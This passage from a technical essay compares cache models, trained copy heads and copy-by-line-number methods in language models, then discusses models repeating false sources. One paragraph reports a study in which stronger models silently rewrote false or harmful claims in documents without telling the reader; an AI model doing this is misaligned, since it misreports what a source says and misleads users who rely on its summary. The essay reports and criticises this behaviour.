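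$$p_{\text{cache}}(v) \propto \sum_{\tau < t:\; x_{\tau+1} = v} \exp(\theta\, h_t \cdot h_\tau), \qquad p(v) = (1-\gamma)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \gamma\, p_{\text{cache}}(v)$$

The only two numbers to set are θ, which controls how strongly the cache favours close matches, and the mixing weight γ. Both were tuned on 100 web documents, and perplexity was measured on another 100.

| Attention | Ordinary model | With cache | Trained with a copy head |
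|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 9.17 | 9.17 | 9.06 |
| Hybrid | 9.20 | 9.20 | 9.06 |
| Last 256 tokens only | 9.65 | 9.63 | 9.24 |

The tuned γ was at most 0.002, so a token with a model probability of 0.30 would rise to at most 0.3014, even if the cache gave it a probability of 1. In the last row, the cache could reach text that the windowed model's attention could not. It still gained only 0.02 points, compared with 0.41 for a trained copy head, because access to the source helps little if the model cannot find the right place in it.

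Caches helped earlier recurrent language models. *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (2016) added one to an already trained recurrent network and reached a test perplexity of 72.1, against 90.3 for an older recurrent system with a simpler cache. In *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*, Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017) found that caches greatly improved trained recurrent models on new kinds of text. The 2026 models were transformers, which can already attend to earlier text, and the test documents resembled their training data. A cache might help them more on unfamiliar text, where trained copy heads also helped more.

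*What Survives the Reset* (2026) suggests that a finished model has less to gain from ready-made copying because it has already learned to copy from its data. The paper gave models a short round of training on natural language before the main pretraining. After 10 million words of pretraining, their perplexity was 45 per cent lower than that of models without this training, but after 300 million words it was only 1 per cent lower. Most of the advantage came from one copying circuit, made up of induction heads and the components that feed them. Transplanting that circuit into an untrained model gave about 80 per cent of the benefit at 30 million words.

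### Why the results differ

The choice of measure explains part of the contrast between CopyGen and the cache. CopyGen typically copied about 140 tokens at a time from the scientific articles. If each token has a 99.8 per cent chance of being right, all 140 are right 76 per cent of the time. Raising the chance for each token to 99.9 per cent increases this to 87 per cent. That increase is about the size of CopyGen's gain on the task, but the same change for every token would lower a perplexity of 9.17 only to 9.16. A cache could therefore, in principle, prevent some copying errors without visibly lowering perplexity.

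The tasks also differ. In CopyGen's tests, most or all of the correct output is in the source, whereas in ordinary web text the next token is often new, and even a repeated word may be easy to predict without copying. The cache uses the same mixing weight for every token, so a weight large enough to help with a repeated surname would lower the probability of the correct token wherever the cache is wrong. A gate that varies by token avoids this, and in the small model whose pointer could not train the backbone, a learned gate and learned matching still lowered perplexity by 0.12.

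Control over which passage is copied matters even when the copying itself cannot fail, because all the risk of error then lies in the selection. In *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026), the model writes line numbers, and a program inserts those lines from the source. With the correct line numbers, the system reproduced all 482 test documents. When Liu shifted the ends of the line ranges at random by up to one line, only 15.48 per cent of the outputs were still exactly right.

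CopyGen and CopyPasteLLM both learned from examples that showed what to select, either where a passage ends or which answer the context supports, while the cache had no such examples. The gains are therefore evidence that training a model to use its source well helps, and much weaker evidence that copying itself helps.

### Copying from a false source

CopyPasteLLM scored 92.8 per cent on FaithEval, which means that it gave the passage's false answer to 92.8 per cent of the questions. GPT-4o, which scored 47.5 per cent, did so about half as often. Long and colleagues told their judging model to assume that the context was absolutely correct, so the training did not reward the model for doubting it. They warn that their method can reproduce incorrect source material word for word.

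Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the source is wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, training raised accuracy on true contexts with one chain of facts from 89.5 to 95.0 per cent. On FaithEval, it raised agreement with false passages from 68.5 to 92.6 per cent, which could mean up to 24 fewer true answers per 100 questions. If both results held for the same questions, the trained model could give fewer true answers than the original once just under one passage in five was false.

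Ordinary models often repeat false information from their sources without any such training. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, had models write text from true, false and fictional data in four languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, faithfulness to the data was only 0.05 points lower for false data than for true data. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested whether models stick to the facts when their prompt is misleading. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so only 13.56 per cent of the time, and larger Qwen3 base models generally did so less often than smaller ones.

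Other models do the reverse. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), better models more often replaced false or harmful claims in the documents they were given, without telling the reader. The paper attributes this to training after pretraining. The Qwen3 result concerns base models, which have not had that training, and the misleading effect there came mainly from worked examples in the prompt. These differences may explain why size had opposite effects. A silent correction can make a summary truer, but it misreports the document, which is a serious fault if the reader wanted to know what the document claims.

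Copying also doesn't prevent errors when the source lacks the answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tested 39 models and found that most faithfulness errors came from answering when the context was insufficient. Long and colleagues assume that the context contains the answer and leave cases where it doesn't to future work. In those cases, a model that has learned to quote may quote something related, and the exact wording could make an unsupported answer look well sourced.
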